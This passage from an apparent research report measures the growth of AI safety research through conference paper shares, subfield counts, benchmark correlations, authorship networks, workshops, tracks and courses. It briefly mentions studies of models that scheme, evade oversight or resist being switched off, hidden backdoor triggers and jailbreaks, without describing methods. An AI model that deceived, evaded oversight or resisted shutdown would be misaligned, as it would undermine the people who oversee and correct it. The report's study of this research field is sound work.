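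New submission categories are a weaker explanation. Conferences ask authors to choose a subject area, and a new area for safety could attract papers or send them to more sympathetic reviewers. It could not affect the classification directly because the models used only titles and abstracts. If categories had been the main cause, the share would probably have jumped at different conferences in different years, as each revised its list, but the tracker's makers found similar shares at all three. The jump also seems to have happened elsewhere. Subtracting the tracker's counts from Silva's gives a share of about 1.4% in 2023 and 3.7% in 2024 for the other seven conferences, though these figures are rough because the two classifiers differ slightly.

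Changing vocabulary is harder to rule out. One model judged the papers from every year with the same prompt, which is better than using a different standard each time, but the prompt uses the language of 2026. The model will easily recognise a paper on "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) but might miss a 2019 paper that described a similar problem in other words. Authors may also have learnt to mention safety in their abstracts.

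Two facts limit how much of the rise this can explain. The model labelled only nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so its false positive rate that year was at most one in 300. False positives could account for the later figures only if that rate had risen sharply. Silva also found that ethics stayed at between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. If authors had simply been adding responsible-sounding sentences, or the model had given such sentences too much weight, the ethics share should have risen as well. This comparison isn't conclusive, because safety might have been fashionable when ethics was not. Still, the best explanation for the jump is that language models gave many more researchers a safety problem to work on, and that definitions and vocabulary then made the change look somewhat larger than it was.

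### Why the share is 8% here and 2% in the whole literature

Most of the gap between the tracker's 8.3% and ETO's 2% comes from the different years they cover. Three-quarters of the tracker's safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, which ETO's figures do not yet cover. Pooling the tracker's papers from 2019 to 2024, as ETO pools its own, gives 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. That is lower than the roughly 3% derived from ETO's data for the same years.

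Leading conferences would show a higher share of safety papers under ETO's definition than they do in the tracker, because the tracker's definition is narrower. Silva looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety under a broad definition that includes robustness. The narrower screening put only 27% of them in safety, with 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. No one has run ETO's classifier on the leading conferences alone, so it is impossible to say how much higher their share would be, or whether they accept proportionally more safety work than other outlets publish. A chart that ran from ETO's 2% to the tracker's 8.3% would therefore be meaningless.

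### When AI helps to write the papers

AI tools now help researchers to find results, run experiments and write papers, so the number of papers can rise much faster than the number of researchers. The clearest example from outside machine learning is the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, which received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the 2027 edition expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. They limited each author to five submissions, made authors' names and papers public and asked for a video of an author explaining the work. The public list nevertheless has 1,665 papers.

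The organisers blame tools that let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. Some of those papers do solve the problems, but the number of extra submissions is a poor measure of how many people work on the theory of computing. STOC also now requires authors to post every submission on arXiv before the deadline, which could add preprints to a corpus like ETO's even if the amount of research stayed the same.

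Submissions to ICLR have grown even faster, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. The 2027 figure exceeds the total for all previous years, according to a tally that Hiemstra (2026) reposted. Some of the new papers are plainly unfinished. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with problems such as blank results or a note to replace invented numbers with real measurements. Shah does not claim that AI wrote them. Conferences encourage some uses of AI. ICLR (2026) offered authors free comments on their drafts from a Google tool, as ICML and NeurIPS had done. In a survey of ICML authors, 31% of respondents with experimental results said the comments had led them to run new experiments.

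This inflation doesn't change safety's share of papers if AI multiplies safety papers and other papers by the same factor. But a share of 8.3% would rise to 12.0% if safety papers tripled while the others doubled, and fall to 5.7% if safety papers doubled while the others tripled. Either change could happen with the same proportion of researchers working on safety as before.

The two factors could easily differ. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements and only about 1% on studies of people, so an AI agent that can write and run code could do much of the work. Ethics papers rely on automated measurements less often, at 69%, so they should be harder to mass-produce. But much other machine learning research is as easy to automate as safety research, so the direction of the overall effect is unclear. The share also fails as a measure if writing assistants tend to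 add a line about safe deployment to abstracts.

Peer review might correct some of this, but only if reviewers are as strict with safety papers as with others. Reviewers use AI as well. Dudík reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned reviewers to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited help from them. Which policy reviewers were assigned had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted. That is only mildly reassuring, because 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey admitted using a language model.

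AI assistance probably had little to do with the jump in 2024, when safety's share nearly tripled, because the total number of accepted papers at the three conferences grew at a similar rate that year (35%) to 2023 (32%) and 2025 (38%). The 2026 figures are more doubtful, given the 70% rise at ICLR and ICML, and the 2027 figures will be more doubtful still. If ICLR 2027 accepted about 27% of submissions, as ICLR and ICML together did in 2026, it would publish some 16,000 papers, more than all three conferences did in 2025. If safety's share stayed the same, the number of safety papers at ICLR would triple even if no one new had started working on safety.

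## What the safety papers are about, and who writes them

Safety papers at the leading conferences range from studies of single artificial neurons to proposals for governing AI, so the total number of papers doesn't show how much research addresses loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The AI Safety Research Tracker gives a better idea, because the language model that identified its 2,328 safety papers also assigned each to one of 17 subfields.

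| Subfield | What the papers study | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models represent information and reach their answers | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to follow instructions, preferences or principles | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs designed to cause failure | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
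| Safeguards | Filters, refusals and other protections against misuse | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising models whose work people cannot easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether models could help with cyberattacks, weapons and the like | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watching models in use for signs of bad behaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 45 | 1.9% |
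| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of goal-seeking systems | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 | 0.3% |
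| Model organisms | Models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | Misuse of AI in biology | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether the interests of AI systems matter morally | 2 | 0.1% |

The five largest subfields account for 81% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Monitoring, dangerous-capability evaluations, and scheming and deception all started with almost no papers.

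The smallest counts probably understate the amount of research. Each paper has only one label, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect when a model is lying may not be counted under scheming and deception. Much safety research also never reaches these conferences, so more people may work on control than the tracker's nine papers suggest.

### A stricter count

One way to approximate the narrow sense of AI safety is to count only the subfields that would make little sense unless models were very capable or untrustworthy. Scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, scheming and deception, control, and model organisms fit that description fairly well. Together they have 320 papers, or 14% of the safety papers and 0.6% of all 55,794 accepted papers.

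Other choices are just as defensible, and they give very different results.

| Subfields counted | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six above, without scalable oversight | 156 | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| The six above | 320 | 13.7% | 0.6% |
| The six, plus red-teaming and safeguards | 805 | 34.6% | 1.4% |
| The six, plus interpretability | 977 | 42.0% | 1.8% |
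| Everything except alignment training and adversarial robustness | 1,573 | 67.6% | 2.8% |

The case for including red-teaming and safeguards is that the narrow sense of AI safety covers catastrophic misuse, and a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent clearly addresses it. But including them would also count work on filters against insults. Interpretability raises a similar problem, since some researchers hope to find hidden goals inside models and others want to know how a model does arithmetic. The share of all accepted papers therefore varies about tenfold with the choice of subfields, so anyone who quotes a strict share should list the subfields it includes.

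These figures also combine eight years of data. If the original six subfields made up the same 14% of safety papers in 2026, they accounted for about 1.1% of that year's accepted papers. Their share may have been higher, because several of them are new.

### Safety research that also improves products

Alignment training and interpretability together make up 48% of the tracker's safety papers, and both are useful even to a company that has no interest in severe risks. A chatbot that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so its developer has a commercial reason to pay for alignment training. Interpretability can help engineers find out why a model makes mistakes. If much of this research would have happened without any concern about severe risks, the growth in safety papers partly reflects the growth of the language-model business.

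Ren and colleagues describe one version of this argument, in which "alignment" has become "business alignment". In this version, developers first reduce human values to people's preferences between answers, then to preferences about tasks like summarising text and completing code. Ren and colleagues list this among several "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against alignment research, because they think only measurements can settle the matter.

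Safety research can also be commercially useful. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably, for example, may both reduce accidents and increase sales. This makes the number of papers a poor guide to how much anyone worries about severe risks. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney (2024) examined companies' incentives to pursue each type of safety research as well as their publications. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers relevant to safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney sorted these into nine approaches and noted two more that universities and civil society had begun to explore but that appeared in none of the companies' papers.

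### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

"Safetywashing" is the presentation of improvements in general capability as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks make this easy, Ren and colleagues built the capability score mentioned earlier from 26 chat models' results on 12 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and looked for the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models:

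capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is the model's standardised score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher score on a safety benchmark always means safer behaviour.

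| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Coping with questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Winning users' votes against other chatbots | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
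| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. The results were similar for training compute, which had a correlation of 83.1% with TruthfulQA scores.

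Similar-sounding measures can behave very differently. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is the fraction of its answers at that confidence that are correct. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose model A always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B always states 80% and is right 90% of the time. It is less well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

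These results count against some subfields much more than others. Scores on benchmarks for alignment with human preferences and for scalable oversight mostly rose with capability, and those two subfields account for 621 papers, or 27% of the tracker's total. The finding casts particular doubt on the stricter count above, because half of it is scalable oversight. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability, which is reassuring about much of the work on red-teaming and safeguards. Ren and colleagues didn't test interpretability, the largest subfield, because it had no well-established benchmarks. They also tested benchmarks rather than papers, and a paper that uses a bad benchmark can still contain a good idea for making models safer.

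They suggest three reasons capability research gets labeled as safety research: a safety team or famous safety researcher produced it, a company wants good publicity, or an applicant wants a grant. All three are plausible, but the correlations can't show how common any of them is.

### Objections and later studies

In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, a reader objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI models, not the benchmarks. Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if a benchmark measured safety perfectly. If developers start removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the negative correlation for weapons could become positive. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the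 models and benchmarks chosen, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding which safety problems will persist as models grow. That seems right. A high correlation is a reason to distrust a benchmark as evidence of safety progress, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark measures only capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of models matters. The study ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The models' ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20 models. On R-Judge's usual measure, F1, the correlation was 0.76, so the same benchmark can look closely tied to capability or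 almost independent of it.

F1 also has a more basic fault, which is that a program that always answers "unsafe" can outscore some models. F1 combines the fraction of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the fraction of unsafe records that a model identifies. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, the program scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so it would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

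In the largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that some safety benchmarks measure capability more than the property they are named after. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks in the same category, although the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, often the only bias result that companies report for new models, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, a model reads only that two people go to the gym and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because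 of prejudice or poor reasoning.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models differently. This may be because a subject like bias has several unrelated parts, so they don't treat it as proof of bad design. Their main results held for models from both before and after October 2024, which is some evidence that the findings aren't limited to one generation of models.

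Even a benchmark that is independent of capability can have little to do with harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks with triggers fixed in advance, and 79% reduced safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. Nearly all the safety papers in Silva's data rely on automated measurements, so these weaknesses probably affect much of the literature.

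### Who writes the papers

Under a broad definition of AI safety, the biggest producers of safety papers are large institutions that are also prominent in the rest of AI. ETO ranked Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top in its 2018–2023 data. Tsinghua University, in fifth place, was the only non-American institution in the top ten.

The tracker's makers looked for links to the safety community by searching each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 in 2026 whose full text they could retrieve.

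Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but the later years show a similar pattern. About 600 papers from the whole period had a link, including 150 from 2026. That leaves about 450 of the roughly 1,330 papers from 2019 to 2025, or one in three. So the linked share in 2026 was about half the average of the previous seven years, if the makers applied the same criteria to both totals.

This is some of the best evidence that safety research has spread beyond the people who founded the field. Linked papers grew from 5 to 150 a year, while the others grew from 4 to 804. If safety organisations and the researchers they train had written most of the new papers, the linked share would have stayed high. The list of organisations also includes the AI companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mila, a large AI research institute in Quebec, so links to safety organisations in the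 strict sense must be rarer still.

Each organisation accounts for only a small share of the papers. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most, with 48. Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind 42, although the makers credited Mila more readily than they credited the companies for papers that its members had only helped with. Google DeepMind has at least one affiliated author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Coefficient Giving is thanked under its old name, Open Philanthropy, in 120 papers, about 5% of the total. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, is thanked in ten.

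Missed links are unlikely to explain the decline. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure from 16% to about 17%. The corrected figure would return to one in three only if they had missed more than half of the links in 2026 and none before. An outdated list is a more worrying possibility. New safety organisations have appeared every year, and researchers at any that aren't on the list are counted as outsiders. A professor who entered the field through a fellowship and now works at an ordinary university would also be counted as an outsider, but correctly, since the field has spread to another institution.

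Relabelling weakens the inference more seriously, because the unlinked authors include researchers who moved from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots. The 804 papers therefore show that most authors of safety papers work outside the safety organisations, but they don't show that these authors have taken up new problems.

### Safety's share of company research

Companies matter more than their number of papers suggests, because they build the most capable models. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's list of publications. Finke used Google's Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

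Safety's share of research output fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Much of Google DeepMind's research concerned applications and experimental capabilities. Finke concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally, despite Anthropic's reputation as the more safety-minded company.

The data provide only weak support for that conclusion. Anthropic's 86 posts cover five years, or about 17 a year. At that rate, if half of a company's posts concern safety on average, chance alone would typically move the share by about 17 percentage points from one year to the next. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so its yearly figures are even noisier. The confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did. Finke also acknowledges that a blog post represents a different amount of work from a paper.

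Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found larger problems. The count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which has many safety posts, so Anthropic's safety share was too low. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share even if it treats language-model safety as the others do. Most importantly, companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so this count, like ETO's company figures, can't show what fraction of researchers' time goes to safety.

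A wider count has the same weakness. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability (12.5%) among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated from January 2020 to March 2025. This share isn't comparable with the 7% for Microsoft and Meta in ETO's data, because the 2025 paper covers only generative AI, includes universities and counts research on reliability after release.

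### Safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller found that growth outside the safety organisations has drawn in people who study AI ethics only to a limited extent, even though ethics researchers also work on harms from AI. They mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, keeping the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the co-authorship ties, 83% were within one community. If authors with purely safety or purely ethics papers had paired up at random, only about half of their ties would have been within one community.

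The two groups were also further apart than chance would produce. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

The study's most striking claim, that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the safety and ethics communities, is weaker. That claim appears in the abstract, but the detailed results concern the best-connected 5% of authors, who lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few very prolific people for their connections, so this concentration has little to do with a divide between safety and ethics.

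The two fields also mix more than the 83% suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. This test is easy to meet, since a single ethics keyword in a safety paper is enough, but it does mean that many researchers don't belong neatly to one field.

AI ethics and AI safety papers also overlap in subject. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. Both dealt with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers came from two specialist conferences, and most of the safety papers came from the websites of selected organisations and researchers. This selection should have made the two literatures look further apart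 than they are, so the evidence for the overlap is more convincing than the evidence for the contrast.

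## Workshops, dedicated conferences and university courses

Counts of safety workshops, conference tracks and university courses show whether the people who run AI's conferences and departments accept safety as a subject. Researchers can write a safety paper without anyone's permission, but a workshop, track or course needs an institution to provide a room, a place in the programme or academic credit. The counts are also an early sign of how many researchers the field will have later, because students tend to take up subjects they can study in a course and publish on at conferences.

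### From workshop to conference

New subjects usually enter machine learning through workshops. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* explains that conferences host workshops but independent organisers run them. The organisers choose papers on one sub-area, and the authors present their work. If interest lasts, a conference may add the subject to its submission categories. A special track goes further, with its own chairs, review criteria and section of the published proceedings. The last step is a separate conference.

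AI ethics went from workshops to an annual conference in only a few years, while AI safety took most of a decade. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the oldest general AI conferences, hosted workshops on AI, ethics and society in 2015 and 2016. The *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* followed in San Francisco in 2017, and in 2018 the subject had an annual conference with AAAI as a sponsor.

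### Safety workshops

None of the 50 workshops at NeurIPS 2016 (then called NIPS) had "safety" or "alignment" in its title. The closest was "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", whose organisers included Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud. In 2017 both helped run the NeurIPS workshop "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", on building systems that reliably do what their users intend, even in unforeseen situations. From 2019, AAAI hosted a yearly workshop called SafeAI, and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) hosted one called AISafety.

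Three later lists of accepted workshops help track the subject at NeurIPS: *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) and a list from NeurIPS (2026). In the table below, the third column counts titles that contain a form of "safe" or "align". The fourth adds titles that mention red teaming, robustness, reliability, security, trust, responsibility, fairness, interpretability or explainability, to come closer to the broad sense of AI safety.

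| Year | Workshops listed | "Safe" or "align" in the title | Any of the wider set of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 0 (0%) | 2 (4%) |
| 2022 | 60 | 1 (1.7%) | 6 (10%) |
| 2024 | 56 | 3 (5.4%) | 10 (18%) |
| 2026 | 102 | 4 (3.9%) | 19 (19%) |

(The 2022 announcement gives a total of 63 but lists only 60.)

The wider group grew from one in 25 workshops to almost one in five, with nearly all of the increase before 2024. The narrower group is too small for its percentages to mean much, since two more workshops in 2026 would have turned its fall since 2024 into a rise.

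Titles are also a crude guide to content. The four for 2026 include a workshop on child safety and one on personalised memory for AI systems, but not "Foundations of Language Model Security" or "Who Verifies the Agents?". The topics of the single safety workshop of 2022 ranged from hidden triggers that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour to the use of machine learning in cyberdefence. One of the three from 2024, on safe generative AI, was closer to AI safety in the narrow sense. NeurIPS (2024) introduced it with the worry that AI systems smarter than humans could put society at risk.

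The same workshop can also appear at several conferences. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists the second edition of "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" for July 2026, and NeurIPS has the third in December. Adding up workshops across conferences would count this group twice. Three of the 44 ICML workshops (7%), including this one, had "safety" or "alignment" in the title.

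Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, but its share of NeurIPS workshops did not rise. How conferences choose workshops probably explains much of the difference. Salim and colleagues turned down some of their many strong proposals on large language models to keep subjects balanced. At ICML in 2026, at least 60 of the 247 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and Neu and Paquette accepted only a handful. It is hard for a subject that already has a few workshops to get more, however many people work on it. Workshop counts are therefore a good way to tell when a subject arrives but a poor measure of its later growth.

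### How much a workshop proves

Proposing a workshop takes little effort. In 2024 NeurIPS limited proposals to three pages, plus two about the organisers. Getting a proposal accepted used to be fairly easy, but it has become much harder.

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
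| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |

The number of workshops at a conference depends heavily on space. ICLR could accept only as many workshops as it had rooms, and it doubled them from 20 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 although proposals rose by only 18% (ICLR, 2026). NeurIPS has 102 workshops in 2026 partly because it is meeting in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta at once. A raw count of safety workshops could easily double because conferences have more space.

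A safety workshop accepted in 2026 is better evidence of approval than one accepted in 2022, when more than half of all proposals succeeded. But that approval may come from very few people. Neu and Paquette chose all 44 ICML workshops themselves and acknowledge that some of the final decisions reflected their personal taste, whereas NeurIPS recruited 353 reviewers for its 2026 proposals.

NeurIPS doesn't pay for speakers' travel, and some past workshops have found outside funding to bring people in. A donor who wants more safety workshops can therefore make a proposal a little more attractive by paying for well-known speakers, but the conference still decides whether to accept it.

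### Subject areas and the AAAI alignment track

By 2024, authors submitting to NeurIPS could choose "safety in machine learning" as their subject area. ICLR grouped safety with fairness, privacy and other "societal considerations" in its 2024 list, and added the word "alignment" to that area in 2025. Organisers evidently expected more authors to describe their work that way. A new label is easy to add to a submission form, though, and the papers submitted under it may be much the same as before.

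AAAI has gone further than the machine learning conferences. It ran a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023, added "responsible" to the track's name in 2024, and introduced a track on AI alignment for its 2025 conference. AAAI said the aim was to put alignment "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

AAAI's alignment track is still small. The AAAI (2025) proceedings contain 66 alignment papers, about 2% of the 3,032 accepted papers reported in Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview*. The AAAI (2026) proceedings contain 106, an increase of 61%. Over the same year, the number of papers under review in the main track nearly doubled to about 23,000, according to AAAI (2026). Authors can also submit safety papers to the main track, so neither alignment count is a total for safety research at AAAI.

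Even a strict count of AI safety papers would include some of these. The 2025 volume has one on whether an AI system would let a person switch it off when each knows things the other doesn't, and the 2026 volume has one on how confirmation bias affects people who supervise AI. Others are only loosely related to the subject, such as a test of how well language models write Chinese essays and a measure of how realistic 3D shapes look, both from 2026. A few of the 2025 papers were about proving that a neural network will behave correctly, for example when its inputs change slightly. They would have suited the earlier track on safe and robust AI just as well, so for them the change of name looks like relabelling. The papers on preference training and jailbreaks, however, seem to cover topics that are new to the track.

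A track also changes who judges the work, and AAAI uses a different rubric for its special tracks than for the main programme. In the call for the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) asks reviewers whether a paper addresses a central problem of safe and aligned AI and whether it engages with earlier alignment research. Authors must choose one track, since the conference will not transfer papers between them. The separate rubric helps research that a general reviewer might find strange, such as a study of how to notice that people are losing the ability to oversee automated AI research, a topic listed in the call. It also makes acceptance by the track weaker evidence of support among AI researchers at large than acceptance by the main programme.

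Hadfield-Menell, who helped organise the 2016 and 2017 workshops, is one of the track's two chairs for 2027. This suggests that a few people, more than the institution itself, brought safety in over a decade. Most new subjects probably get established this way, and it is consistent with safety becoming mainstream as long as the authors and reviewers come from a wider group than the founders.

### A conference of its own

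The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. ICT4Peace (2025), a foundation that took part, reported that the conference came shortly before a government summit on AI in the same city. Entry was free but by invitation, and applicants had to send a statement of interest or an abstract (Civic Tech Field Guide, *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*).

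The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026, according to *IASEAI2026 Conference* (2026) by DFKI, a German research centre whose staff organised a workshop there. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended.

The second conference also has formal proceedings, which AAAI Press handles. The volume that IASEAI (2026) published in July has 58 items on a wide range of subjects. One paper tests whether advanced models can evade oversight and recognise their own situation, and another proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Others cover AI companies' environmental policies and the prediction of foot complications in diabetic patients. The volume also includes Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide between safety and ethics researchers.

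A field may get its own conference because it has matured or because its researchers had trouble publishing elsewhere. Trouble publishing doesn't explain IASEAI, at least for technical work. The AI Safety Research Tracker found 999 safety papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026, about 17 times as many as the IASEAI proceedings contain. Technical safety research would hardly shrink without IASEAI. The conference seems more useful for law, policy and social science, which the machine learning conferences seldom publish. It also gives people who would otherwise attend different events a place to meet.

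### University courses

There appears to be no systematic count of university courses on AI safety. Researchers have mapped AI degree programmes at hundreds of American institutions, but this doesn't show which courses deal with safety. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen come closest in *Beyond Prompting*, which surveys safety curricula around the world. They found that government policy in Japan strongly supports the subject, but that relatively few courses there teach students both to use AI and to test its safety systematically.

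Any count of university teaching on AI safety would have to separate full courses, single lectures and student-run reading groups. A full course has a syllabus, assessed work and academic credit, so a department must have approved it and found someone to teach it. A single lecture on safety in a general AI or ethics course reaches more students but needs only one lecturer's decision. Reading groups now exist at many universities and need no faculty approval. They show that students want to learn about safety, and sometimes that the university doesn't yet teach it.

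Full courses go back at least to autumn 2018, when Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch taught a graduate course at the University of California, Berkeley, on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant published material from the course and urged other universities to run similar courses.

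Enrolment figures are hard to find, but it is possible to estimate one for Harvard. Barak's website has a student evaluation, the *Q Report* (2026), which appears to be for this course. Twelve students rated the discussion sections, and the response ratio was 18%:

enrolment ≈ 12 / 0.18 ≈ 67 students

That is a large class beside a field with about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. Of course, most of the students will probably go into other work, and many may have enrolled mainly to learn about language models. Courses measure the supply of people who could work on safety, and only later data on their careers could show how many do. (Fellowships outside universities, which aim more directly at jobs in the field, are a separate route.)

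Outsiders are also more likely to hear about courses at universities like Berkeley and Harvard. Harvard's course is well documented because its staff wrote about it in English on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers. A similar course in Chinese or Portuguese could run for years without appearing on any list these researchers compile. Informal rankings have the same bias. In 2020 Yampolskiy published a list of the ten best universities for AI safety, with Oxford, Berkeley and Cambridge at the top, and described it as "biased opinion". He considered search results, reputation, papers and full-time researchers, all of which favour universities that are already famous.

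Counting courses by title is also unreliable. A class called "trustworthy machine learning" may mostly cover attacks against language models, while one called "AI safety" may be mainly about bias. A useful method would be to follow a fixed sample of universities in several countries, read their syllabuses each year using one definition of AI safety, and calculate safety courses as a share of all AI courses.

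### Centres, doctoral programmes and who pays

A research centre or doctoral programme is a bigger commitment than a course, but the money often comes from outside the university. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Critch was working there when he and Russell taught their course in 2018. The grant helped bring together the people who taught the course, though it didn't pay for the course directly. A rise in the number of safety courses may therefore partly reflect what donors chose to fund a few years earlier.

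Governments also fund some of this work. In 2019 King's College London and Imperial College London opened a centre for doctoral training in safe and trusted AI, with funding from UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder. Because safety had to compete with other AI subjects for this money, it is better evidence that the field is becoming mainstream than a grant from a donor whose purpose is to build the field. However, the centre concentrates on AI methods that use explicit models and logical rules, so that people can check what a system will do. Its students belong in a broad count of the AI safety field, but few would appear in a narrow one.

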